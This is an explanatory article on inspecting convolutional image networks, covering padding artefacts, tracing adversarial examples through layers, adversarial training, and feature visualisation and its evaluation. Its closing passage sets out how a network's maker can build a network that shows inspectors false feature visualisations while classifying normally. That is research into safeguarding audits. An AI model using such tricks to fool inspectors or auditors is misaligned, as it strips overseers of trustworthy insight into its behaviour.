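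The team retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 at 226 pixels to check whether a larger input alone explained the gains, and saw no further improvement. But a 226-pixel input also gives a first map of 113, so only the first of the five halving layers has uneven padding, and every later map is the same size as with 225. The check therefore can't separate the effect of even padding from that of slightly larger maps. A more informative comparison is ResNet-18 at 224 pixels with circular padding, which fills each border with values from the opposite side of the map. It reached 70.28%, almost the same as at 225, and its average filters were also highly symmetric, although its maps were no larger than those of the original 224-pixel network.

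### Counting the paths from each pixel

Padding also affects how many chances each pixel has to influence the output. Without padding, a 3×3 filter covers a corner pixel at only one position, but it covers a pixel in the interior at nine. The team called this inequality foveation, after the fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision. For a single 3×3 layer with stride 1, the counts are:

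| Padding | Corner pixel | Edge pixel, away from corners | Pixel diagonally inside the corner | Interior pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Zeros, 1 pixel | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Mirror, leaving out the border pixels | 4 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| Mirror, including them (symmetric) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Circular | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

These differences grow with depth. After two layers with zero padding, 25 paths lead from a corner pixel to the output and 81 from an interior pixel. Without padding, the corner pixel would have only one. To count the paths through a whole network, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight to 1 and used backpropagation to compute how much each pixel affects the sum of the last convolutional layer's outputs. With these weights, each path adds 1, so the result for a pixel is its number of paths. The pixel-path map shows these counts as an image.

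The map for ResNet-50 is symmetric when the input is 257×257 pixels. At 256×256, the padding is uneven in every halving layer, and pixels on the right and bottom have fewer paths. The map also has a checkerboard pattern, because a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels more often than their neighbours. Border effects reach about twice as far in ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers with filters larger than one pixel. They also take up a larger share of smaller images.

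A pixel-path map depends only on the architecture and the input size, so a designer can draw one before training. But it doesn't take the trained weights into account, so it can't show how much the network relies on the border. In *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues turned the counts into an interactive page where a reader can choose a padding method, click a pixel and see every filter position that includes it.

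Symmetric and circular padding treat all pixels equally by this count, but zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster, according to *Mind the Pad*. Circular padding joins opposite sides of the image, which makes sense for a panorama but can create false edges in an ordinary photograph. Zero padding may also help a network work out where things are, which some tasks require. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examines this need in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and receive each patch's position as an extra input. Removing the position input improved accuracy on satellite images but greatly reduced it on photographs of house numbers.

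### A procedure for finding artefacts

The team then turned these methods into a general procedure. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, recommend averaging the feature maps of each layer first and opening individual maps only where the average looks suspicious. They use three kinds of artificial input:

- A constant image should produce constant maps, so faint lines, grids and checkerboards become visible.
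- Random noise should produce noisy maps without structure, so any regular pattern comes from the network.
- A single object on a plain background shows how the network's structure alters the response to a real feature.

They tried the third input on DeepLab-V3, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. One layer responded in nine places to an image containing only one stimulus. The distance between the responses matched the layer's dilation, the spacing between the pixels that its filter reads. In the same layer, an all-zero image left most of the feature maps constant but produced several lines in others. The lines also appeared with real images, so they could interfere with the segmentation, but the paper does not measure how much harm they did.

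The procedure can also connect faults in the maps to faults in the weights. For every 3×3 layer of ResNet-50, Alsallakh and colleagues compared the average filter with the average of the 3×3 patches that the filters read. A few hundred images were enough to estimate the average patch well. At an input size of 224 pixels, the lopsided average patches appeared at the halving layers or just before them, and the average filters of the halving layers were lopsided in a similar way. At 225 pixels, both became symmetric. One average filter was lopsided even though its average patch was not, which does not fit the explanation, but it also became symmetric at 225 pixels.

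A lopsided filter can reflect the training data rather than a fault. The team notes that filters trained on handwriting may be lopsided because the letters contain many vertical strokes. Comparing networks trained with different input sizes or padding helps to distinguish the two causes. The averages are harder to interpret for filters larger than 3×3.

Networks can sometimes learn to compensate for poor padding. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares padding methods in a CNN that increases the resolution of images. After training, errors near the border were about the same size with every method, including zero padding. The overall error was slightly higher with zero padding, perhaps because the network used some of its capacity to correct the border. The traffic-light detector also trained with zero padding, but it did not learn to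 correct the blind band.

The 2021 follow-up says that its methods can improve both accuracy and robustness to shifts. For ImageNet, it cites *Mind the Pad*, which reports accuracy at the two input sizes but does not measure how predictions change when images move. The only evidence of better shift robustness therefore comes from the traffic-light detector, where the team mapped the score by position.

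Applying padding evenly would not make a network fully insensitive to shifts. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (2020) finds that none of the popular CNNs it tests computes the same features for all shifted copies of an image. Blurring feature maps before shrinking them, a remedy for aliasing, made the features more stable under small shifts but did not significantly help with large ones. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) finds that the accuracy of VGG-based CNNs follows a repeating pattern as the image shifts. Accuracy peaks when the size of the shift matches the pooling stride and falls in between, because only matching shifts line the image up with the same pooling windows.

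### Why average accuracy hid the blind band

A test score combines results from every position. Suppose that 5% of the lights in a test set lie in a blind band, and the detector misses all of these but finds 90% of the others. It finds 85.5% of all lights, the same share as a detector that misses 14.5% at random. *Mind the Pad* does not report how many test lights lay in the band. The original detector's average precision was 49.58% at an overlap of 0.50, so it was making many errors on these small objects, and a few more at one height would not have stood out.

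A detector that misses lights at random will probably find a given light within the next few frames, but one that misses lights in a certain band of heights can keep missing a light for as long as it stays in that band.

Networks with similar average accuracy can differ widely in how well they handle shifted images. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares a small vision transformer with a version designed to avoid aliasing. The standard network classified 70.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and the redesigned one 70.5%. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under the worst whole-pixel shift, the standard network scored 50.9% and the redesigned one 69.9%.

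Test images also cover some positions much better than others. Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle, and Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, found that objects in ImageNet are rarely in the corners. They cut objects out of the images, resized them and pasted them onto backgrounds with the original object removed. When the object was 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, a ResNet-50 classified 38.6% correctly at the centre and 32.5% in the top right corner. At 112 pixels wide, the figures were 65.9% and 64.2%. Position mattered more for small objects, although size had a larger effect than position. *HiddenObjects* (2026) reports a similar bias in the widely used detection datasets COCO and VOC, where objects cluster near the centre.

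A test that deliberately varies position can find such faults without looking inside the network. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt describes. They chose one location in each of 179 street scenes and used an image generator to paint 20 different objects there. The detectors missed no objects in most scenes but almost every object in some, and the team concluded that location mattered more than the kind of object. Unlike the zero-image test, this experiment does not identify the cause, which could be padding, the training data or the background at that location.

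## Following adversarial images through the layers

The traffic-light detector's blind band came from its padding, and an all-zero image was enough to reveal it. Failures under attack are harder to diagnose. An adversarial example and its original look almost identical but are classified differently, so their activations must diverge somewhere in the network. An inspector can find where by running both images through the network and comparing their feature maps layer by layer.

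AEVis is a tool for making this comparison. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They developed it with researchers who had won two contests in attacking CNNs at the NIPS machine-learning conference. These researchers could fool networks reliably, but it took them a long time to explain why a particular attack succeeded.

### Choosing which units to compare

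A single layer can have thousands of feature maps, so the inspector needs a way to pick the important ones. The attackers usually picked the most active ones. For a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, ranking by activity placed a unit that responds to balls above one that responds to dogs' heads.

AEVis instead looks for the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the prediction. Let $p(x)$ be the network's output for image $x$. Each map $j$ in a layer gets a value $z_j$, which is 1 if the tool keeps the map and 0 if it silences it, and $p(x;z)$ is the output with only the kept maps active. The tool minimises

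$$\big(p(x)-p(x;z)\big)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_j z_j\Big)^2$$

The first term penalises a change in the prediction and the second penalises keeping many maps. There are too many combinations to try them all, so AEVis handles one layer at a time, lets $z_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, and estimates the change from derivatives:

$$p(x)-p(x;z)\approx\sum_j(1-z_j)\,\mathbf{a}_j\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial \mathbf{a}_j}$$

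Here $\mathbf{a}_j$ holds the activations of map $j$. Suppose a layer has three maps, for balls, heads and ears, with activations of 9, 4 and 3 and derivatives of 0, 0.1 and 0.15. Their contributions are 0, 0.4 and 0.45. The ball map is the most active, but silencing it changes nothing. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 divided by the square of the number of maps, which is about 0.011 here. The objective to be minimised is then about 0.04 with the head and ear maps, 0.1 with all three, and about 0.17 with only the ear map, so the tool drops the ball map.

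For the real sheepdog photograph, AEVis selected units for ears and heads but not the ball unit. It also selected a unit that responded to white stripes with dark edges. The team could not explain this unit until they loaded more pictures of the breed and saw that many sheepdogs have a white stripe between their dark-coloured eyes.

The team calls the selected maps and their connections a datapath. The estimate used to select them has the same weakness as a saliency map, because derivatives describe small changes and silencing a whole feature map is a large one.

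### The panda that became a monkey

The attackers made an adversarial version of each of 1,000 images. ResNet-101, a CNN with 101 layers, correctly classified 96.3% of the originals but 0.9% of the altered images. One of the attackers chose a panda image whose altered version the network labelled as a guenon, a kind of monkey. He added ten more panda images whose altered versions were also labelled as guenons, and compared the 11 originals with their adversarial versions.

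AEVis measured the similarity between the activity produced by each original image and its adversarial counterpart at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity stayed close to 1 through the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and fell to 0 by the end. At the layer with the sharp drop, the unit whose activity differed most responded to black patches that look like a panda's ear. It was active for the original pandas but not for the adversarial ones. In the next layer examined, a unit for panda faces showed the same difference.

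This explained why the network no longer labelled the image "panda", but not why the new label was "guenon". The attacker compared the altered panda with ordinary monkey pictures and found that a unit for monkey faces was active in the top right corner. The photograph has a dark strip between two bright strips there, as a guenon's face does.

The same altered image fooled VGG-16 for a different reason. VGG-16 labelled the panda a beagle, with a probability of 0.46, and a unit that responds to beagles' black noses was active at the panda's black ear. The attackers had not designed their images against VGG-16, which classified 22.4% of them correctly, compared with 84.8% of the originals. An explanation for one network's error may therefore not apply to another network, even for the same image.

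Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in an extended paper also called *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a flaw in the way AEVis chose its datapaths. In a small CNN they trained, two units both responded to deer heads, and the tool could choose either. Two images that the network processed in nearly the same way could therefore receive different datapaths. The new version extracts the datapaths one after another and penalises each for differing from those already found:

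$$\big(p(x)-p(x;z)\big)^2+\lambda|z|+\gamma\sum_{j}\lVert z^{j}-z\rVert_2$$

Here $z^j$ are the earlier datapaths. The new version also finds $z$ by training it directly, which takes a few minutes but is more accurate than the estimate from derivatives. An inspector can select an active region of a feature map and trace which units in earlier layers contributed to it.

The same attacker studied the same panda again with the improved tool, and this time traced the failure to an earlier layer, where a unit detects boundaries between black and white. In the adversarial image, this unit missed the outline of the ear, and it was the largest contributor to the failures he examined in three later layers.

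The explanation for the monkey also changed. The dark strip alone could not be the cause, because it is also in the original photograph, where the monkey-face unit does not respond to it. The trace led back to a unit for animals' eyes, which responded to a small spot in the corner that the attack seemed to have created. Together, the "eye" and the strip resembled the layout of a monkey's face.

The supposed root cause moved to an earlier layer when the tool improved, which is a reason for caution. The 2020 explanation rests on activation maps and computed contributions. A more direct test would be to restore the edge unit's normal activity while the network processes the adversarial image and check whether the "panda" label returns. Neither paper reports such a test.

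### How common the pattern is

In the case studies, an adversarial image's datapath leaves the original's and joins that of the wrong class. Cao and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They counted a case only if the datapath moved steadily away from the original's and towards the wrong class's through each of the last eight layers, with the difference greatest at the end. Across 100 ImageNet classes, they found this pattern in 4.2% of adversarial images when they compared each with the most similar image of the wrong class. With an earlier extraction method, the figure was 1.1%. For pandas, the figures were 6.1% and 5.1%.

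Requiring eight moves in the same direction is strict. If each were a coin toss, all eight would match the pattern only 0.4% of the time. The low rates therefore don't show that most attacks work differently, but the clean separation and merging seen in the panda are uncommon by this measure. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives a possible reason, finding that adversarial images produce new patterns of activity in late layers and don't merely take on the appearance of another class.

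AEVis did not make any network harder to attack. Liu and colleagues suggested that knowing a few vulnerable units would allow more targeted defences, and two years later Cao and colleagues still listed such defences as future work. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues continued the search for vulnerable units.

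### Altering a scene live

AEVis starts from existing attacks. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a browser-based tool that helps users look for weaknesses they don't yet know about. Users can turn, light or blur a 3D scene, such as a dog or a racing car, or place it on another background. The network's top five classes and the activation maps of chosen units update as the scene changes.

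Users can compare the standard InceptionV1 side by side with an adversarially trained version. In adversarial training, each step first attacks the images and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked versions correctly. Sietzen and colleagues started this training from the standard network's weights so that each unit would keep roughly the same role and users could compare its activity in the two versions.

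Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool, most of them for about an hour. Two had helped to design it, so they were not neutral judges. Their observations included the following:

- Three were surprised by how easily zooming or rotating the object upset the adversarially trained network.
- Two noticed that this network was also sensitive to the background. Its probability for "racer" was 11% on grass and 7% on plain green.
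- One verified that adversarial attacks affected only the standard network. In an example with a fire engine, an attack cut the probability of the correct class to 0.1% in the standard network and 6% in the adversarially trained one.
- One expected a version trained on images repainted in various artistic styles to be more sensitive to blur than the standard network. In the scene he tried, it was not.

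Sietzen and colleagues then tested the observations about backgrounds and rotation on a different network, ResNet-50. For backgrounds, they used an existing set of photographs with deliberately misleading backgrounds. The standard network classified 22.3% correctly and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely better than the 11.1% expected from guessing. Backgrounds may not explain the whole gap, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images too, and the paper does not give the two networks' accuracy on the same objects with normal backgrounds.

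For rotation, they rendered four 3D objects from seven angles between −70° and 70°, at two heights and two distances, which gave 112 images. They took one angle as the reference and measured how far the class scores moved at the others:

$$f=\sum_{v}\frac{\lVert \mathbf{l}^{*}-\mathbf{l}^{v}\rVert_2}{s}$$

Here $\mathbf{l}^{*}$ holds the ten highest scores in the reference view, $\mathbf{l}^{v}$ holds the scores of the same ten classes in view $v$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the class scores in the reference view. Dividing by $s$ allows a fair comparison between networks with different score ranges. A network whose scores never change gets 0. The adversarially trained network's scores fluctuated considerably more for three of the four objects. The objects tested were those already supplied with Perturber, so the test extends the finding to another network but not to new objects.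 The test also measures changes in scores, which do not always produce a wrong answer.

Adversarial training had therefore made the network more robust to one kind of change and apparently less robust to two others. Sietzen and colleagues report that most of their insights came from watching the network's predictions, and that the same approach could work on a network whose internals are hidden. They still considered activation maps essential for learning which image features influence a decision, but finding the relevant units among thousands took time.

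### Reusing robust early layers

The Perturber project also produced a method for making a network more robust. Sietzen (2022), in *Visual Analytics for Convolutional Neural Network Robustness*, a master's thesis, compared standard and robust training through feature visualisation as well as the live tool. Sietzen's poster for the thesis gives the training recipe, which he tested on a ResNet-18:

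1. Train one network adversarially.
2. Copy its early layers, for example the first two blocks of a ResNet, into a new network.
3. Freeze those layers and train the rest on ordinary images.

Adversarial training is slow because every step has to compute an attack, so reusing the early layers of an adversarially trained network could save time. The poster reports greater robustness to adversarial examples with a "negligible decrease of accuracy", but gives no figures for either. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection of full adversarial training the new network keeps. The poster also mentions no test of whether the new network inherits the sensitivity to rotation and backgrounds.

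Other experiments support the emphasis on early layers. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* describes experiments on trained VGG and ResNet networks using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers retrained only the layers before or after a chosen point, using either adversarial or ordinary images. The networks were robust if and only if their early layers had learned from adversarial images, either originally or during retraining. One combination, in which the early layers were already robust and the later layers were retrained on ordinary images, is close to Sietzen's recipe.

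Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) also trained parts of VGG and ResNet networks adversarially on CIFAR-10. In *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, they reached the less absolute conclusion that every layer contributes to robustness but earlier ones matter more. They followed attacks through the networks using the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which compares the size of the disturbance with that of the normal activity. Unlike AEVis, the ratio doesn't show what the affected units detect, but it gives one number per layer that is easy to compare between networks.

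These results fit the AEVis panda image, whose misclassification began at an edge detector. But the panda is only one image, and the evidence that early layers confer resistance comes from retraining those layers and attacking the retrained network. Surviving a set of attacks is also weaker evidence than a proof that no small change can alter the network's answer. Whether to update all of a network or only part of it remains an open design choice. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) includes it among the decisions developers face when they adapt a large pretrained network to be robust on a smaller dataset.

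### A map of one layer's activity

An inspector can also use a network's internal activity to design an attack by hand. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) introduced a map of the activation patterns that occur in a layer across many images. The method places similar patterns near each other, divides the map into a grid, averages the patterns in each cell, and synthesises an image for each average. In InceptionV1, some regions of the map show animal ears, and others show buildings, food or watery backgrounds.

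Each cell is also labelled with the class it most supports. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* chooses this label using a linear approximation of the cell's effect on the class scores, the same kind of estimate that underlies gradient saliency. Cells that represent more activations appear larger. The map shows combinations of units that occur together, which pictures of single units can miss.

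Comparing the cells for two similar classes can suggest what separates them. For example, noodles appeared among the patterns that support "wok" over "frying pan". The map alone could not establish that noodles influence the decision, but this was confirmed by a test in which pasting a patch of noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan could change the answer to "wok". The patch is easy to see, unlike the alteration to the panda, and nobody planted the network's response to it, as an attacker would with a trojan. To protect the network, developers would still have to change the training, for example by adding photographs of frying pans with noodles in them, and test again.

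### Removing features instead of opening the network

Behavioural tests change a network's input and record its output without examining its units. Researchers have used them in a long dispute over whether CNNs recognise objects mainly by texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while CNNs mostly classified them by texture.

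In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object to the design of that experiment. The "texture" in those images also carried colour and pieces of outline, and it filled the background as well as the object. Human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The experiment also forced a choice between conflicting cues, and the cue a network favours in that case may not be the one it needs in ordinary images.

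Burgert and colleagues removed one feature at a time instead. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape, smoothed away texture while keeping edges, or removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images in 16 categories. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a share of accuracy on the original images:

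| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

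The ResNet-50 with basic training lost the most accuracy when images were shuffled to remove local shape, although the pieces still contained their texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, the same architecture retained more than twice as much accuracy, so the weakness does not come from the architecture alone. Some other CNNs with newer training still did badly, including EfficientNet, which retained 24.0%.

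The comparison between shape and texture is less even than it looks in the table. By the team's measures, shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of an image's shape information, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of its texture. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces. Comparing networks with people on the same images avoids part of this problem. In that comparison, the basic ResNet-50 depended more than people did on both features. It lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost about 2%. The experiment is good evidence that these networks need more than texture, but weaker evidence that texture matters little to them.

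A result from Perturber had seemed to suggest the opposite. When Sietzen and colleagues shuffled the image of the dog using a 7×7 grid, the standard InceptionV1 still predicted a dog breed. But this was a single scene, and 90 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so many different predictions would have counted as correct. Behavioural tests are easy enough to run on hundreds of images and a dozen networks, which helps detect this kind of accident.

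The features a network relies on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. The networks for everyday photographs depended most on shape, the medical ones were more sensitive to the loss of colour, and the aerial and satellite ones were the most sensitive to the loss of texture. These results do not identify the units responsible. Alsallakh's team had evidence of GoogLeNet's reliance on colour from both a unit and a behavioural test.

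## What the units of InceptionV1 respond to, and how far their pictures can be trusted

Researchers have examined the units of InceptionV1 more closely than those of any other CNN. The network, in which Alsallakh's team found the unit for red objects, dates from 2014 and has thousands of units. Researchers identify each one by layer and number, so 4e:55 is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e. To find out what a unit does, an inspector can synthesise an image that activates it strongly, or read the weights that connect it to other units. Experiments have since measured how much the synthesised images help people. In October 2026, one of the researchers who first described InceptionV1's most confusing units argued that he and his colleagues had misread them.

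### Synthesising an image for a unit

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise, computes how the unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The result is an approximate solution to

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\big[a_u(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

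Here $a_u(x)$ is the average of unit $u$'s feature map for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that the unit responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples and traces them partly to strides and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the derivatives. The pixel-path map of ResNet-50 had a checkerboard for the same reason.

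One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. If the penalty $R$ is the sum of the squared differences, a row of 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, and a row of 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore suppresses fine noise more than a clean edge, but it still discourages the edge, which may be what the unit detects. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect, and an edge-preserving smoothing filter weakens edges less.

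Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up with the network's strides stops doing so when the image moves by a pixel, while an eye or a wheel still activates it. The images in *Feature Visualization* were optimised for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by smaller ones, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%.

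The strongest constraint is to search only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic pictures. This gives the most lifelike results, but the viewer can't tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

The designers also changed how the optimiser searches the space of images. They expressed each image as a sum of waves, scaled so that coarse patterns count as much as fine ones, and separated colours that usually vary together. This changes which step is steepest but leaves the best possible image unchanged. It produced better pictures sooner, but the designers could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different results.

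A clean picture can still show only part of what a unit responds to. The first image for unit 4a:143 looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the optimiser had to produce several different images at once, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Real photographs that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat. Requiring the images to differ can also add irrelevant details, so these sets need checking against real images too.

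Newer methods change the derivative instead of adding penalties. In the backward pass, a ReLU normally passes the whole signal or blocks it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) lets part of the signal through, depending on how close the ReLU was to switching. With a spread of 1, a ReLU with an input of −0.5 passes 31% of the signal instead of none, and one with an input of 0.5 passes 69% instead of all. Ten steps of this method added the neck, eyes and beak of an ostrich to ordinary photographs that contained no ostrich, while ordinary gradients produced mostly noise under the same settings. Across two CNNs and a transformer, the new derivative scored better in 46 of 60 comparisons with gradient methods, but these computed scores did not measure whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do.

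### From windows and wheels to a car

A synthesised image shows what activates a unit, but an inspector has to read the weights to see how the network computes the response. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls a set of units and the weights between them a circuit. One of its examples is a unit in the layer mixed4c that detects cars. This unit takes its input from earlier units that detect windows and wheels, and its weights favour windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom.

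Invented 2×2 weights show how this works:

$$W_{\text{window}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad W_{\text{wheel}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For an upright car, the window map has ones in its top row and the wheel map has ones in its bottom row. Each map contributes 2, so the car unit's sum is 4. If the car is upside down, each contributes −2, and the ReLU turns the sum of −4 into 0. A row of windows with no wheels below it gives 2. Based on these weights, the unit should respond weakly or not at all to overturned cars, which an inspector can test.

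Olah and colleagues gave their most thorough evidence for a family of curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each unit responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Synthesised images for these units showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. Drawings of curves also activated them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the team rotated a photograph, one unit's response weakened as that of the unit for the next orientation grew.

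The weights were consistent with this explanation. Each curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Along the path of the curve, it has positive weights for those with a similar orientation and negative weights for those with the opposite orientation. Later units for circles and spirals take their input from the curve detectors. The team also set all the weights by hand according to this explanation and obtained units that behaved much like the trained ones.

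This is far stronger evidence than a picture alone, but many smaller weights remain unexplained, and the published weights merge two successive layers and ignore the ReLU between them. The team also could not rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the same units. Their view that most units are understandable came from thousands of hours of studying individual neurons, far more time than most developers could spend on a network before release.

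### Testing whether the pictures help people

A picture of a unit is useful to an inspector if it helps them predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference pictures for a unit, which were either images synthesised with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, a task in which guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

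In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between those who knew CNNs and those who didn't. Choosing units with unusually clear pictures, as is common in publications, made a small, statistically insignificant difference.

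The task may favour photographs. The correct answer came from the same collection as the photographic references, so a participant could sometimes succeed by matching backgrounds without knowing what the unit detects. *Feature Visualization* had argued that synthesis avoids this confusion.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each. In one copy they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other the square that reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Matching backgrounds is little help in this task, because both copies show the same scene. The team recruited 323 online workers, and two of the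 researchers also did the task.

| Task | With synthesised images | With photographs | With no reference pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same, with one reference picture | 65% | 73% | – |
| Choose between two covered copies of one photograph | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Photographs lost their advantage over synthesised images in the covering task, but synthesised images did not gain one. Synthesised images raised accuracy by only about 7 points compared with seeing no example images. Always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, without any information about the unit. The researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. Results varied greatly between units. The square had a fixed size,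 so it could not always cover exactly the part that mattered, and the pictures might help more with a more precise intervention.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of task on nine networks and found none easier to predict than InceptionV1. The study covered 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from the old InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images. For every network, participants were more accurate with photographs, at about 80%, than with synthesised images. Synthesised images were clearly more useful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the standard one, but still less useful than photographs.

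That 80% applies to the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs come from the extremes of the unit's activity. For two of the networks, the team also used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthesised images fell close to chance. An inspector who knows a unit's strongest examples may therefore know little about how it behaves on most images the network meets in use. The team estimates that testing people on all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, which is one reason to look for automatic ways of labelling units.

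### Altering a network to show false pictures

A network's maker can also falsify the pictures an inspector sees. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that show whatever picture their maker wants while classifying photographs almost as before. This works because a synthesised image looks nothing like a photograph at any stage, from the first noise to the finished picture.

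Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The team trained a small classifier $E$ that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image undergoing synthesis. They then combined the three into a new unit $A$, using a large constant $k$. In simplified form:

$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

Let $k$ be 100. For a photograph of a feather with $F=8$, $D=1$ and $E=1$, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ responds exactly as the feather unit does. During synthesis $E$ is 0, which shuts off $C$ and leaves $A$ equal to $D$, so the optimiser moves towards an image of a doughnut. An inspector would label $A$ a doughnut unit, although in photographs it responds only to feathers.

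Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that they could shuffle the pictures among all the units in its last layer or replace them with the *Mona Lisa*. Top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier used to tell photographs from synthesised images was right 99.49% of the time.

A second method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to one layer of a ResNet-50 that do not respond to ordinary images, only to those unnaturally high levels of activation. All 512 units of the layer then produced nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such a method to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues did not know whether this would become a realistic threat, and an auditor who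 could study the architecture might notice the added parts. They still concluded that an auditor who did not train the network should not rely on these pictures.

Most developers have no reason to deceive themselves, so the team also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They chose the last layer because each unit there stands for a known class. If the picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the team measured the correlation $r$ between two patterns of activity and placed it on a scale:

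$$s=\frac{r_{\text{picture, photo}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}$$

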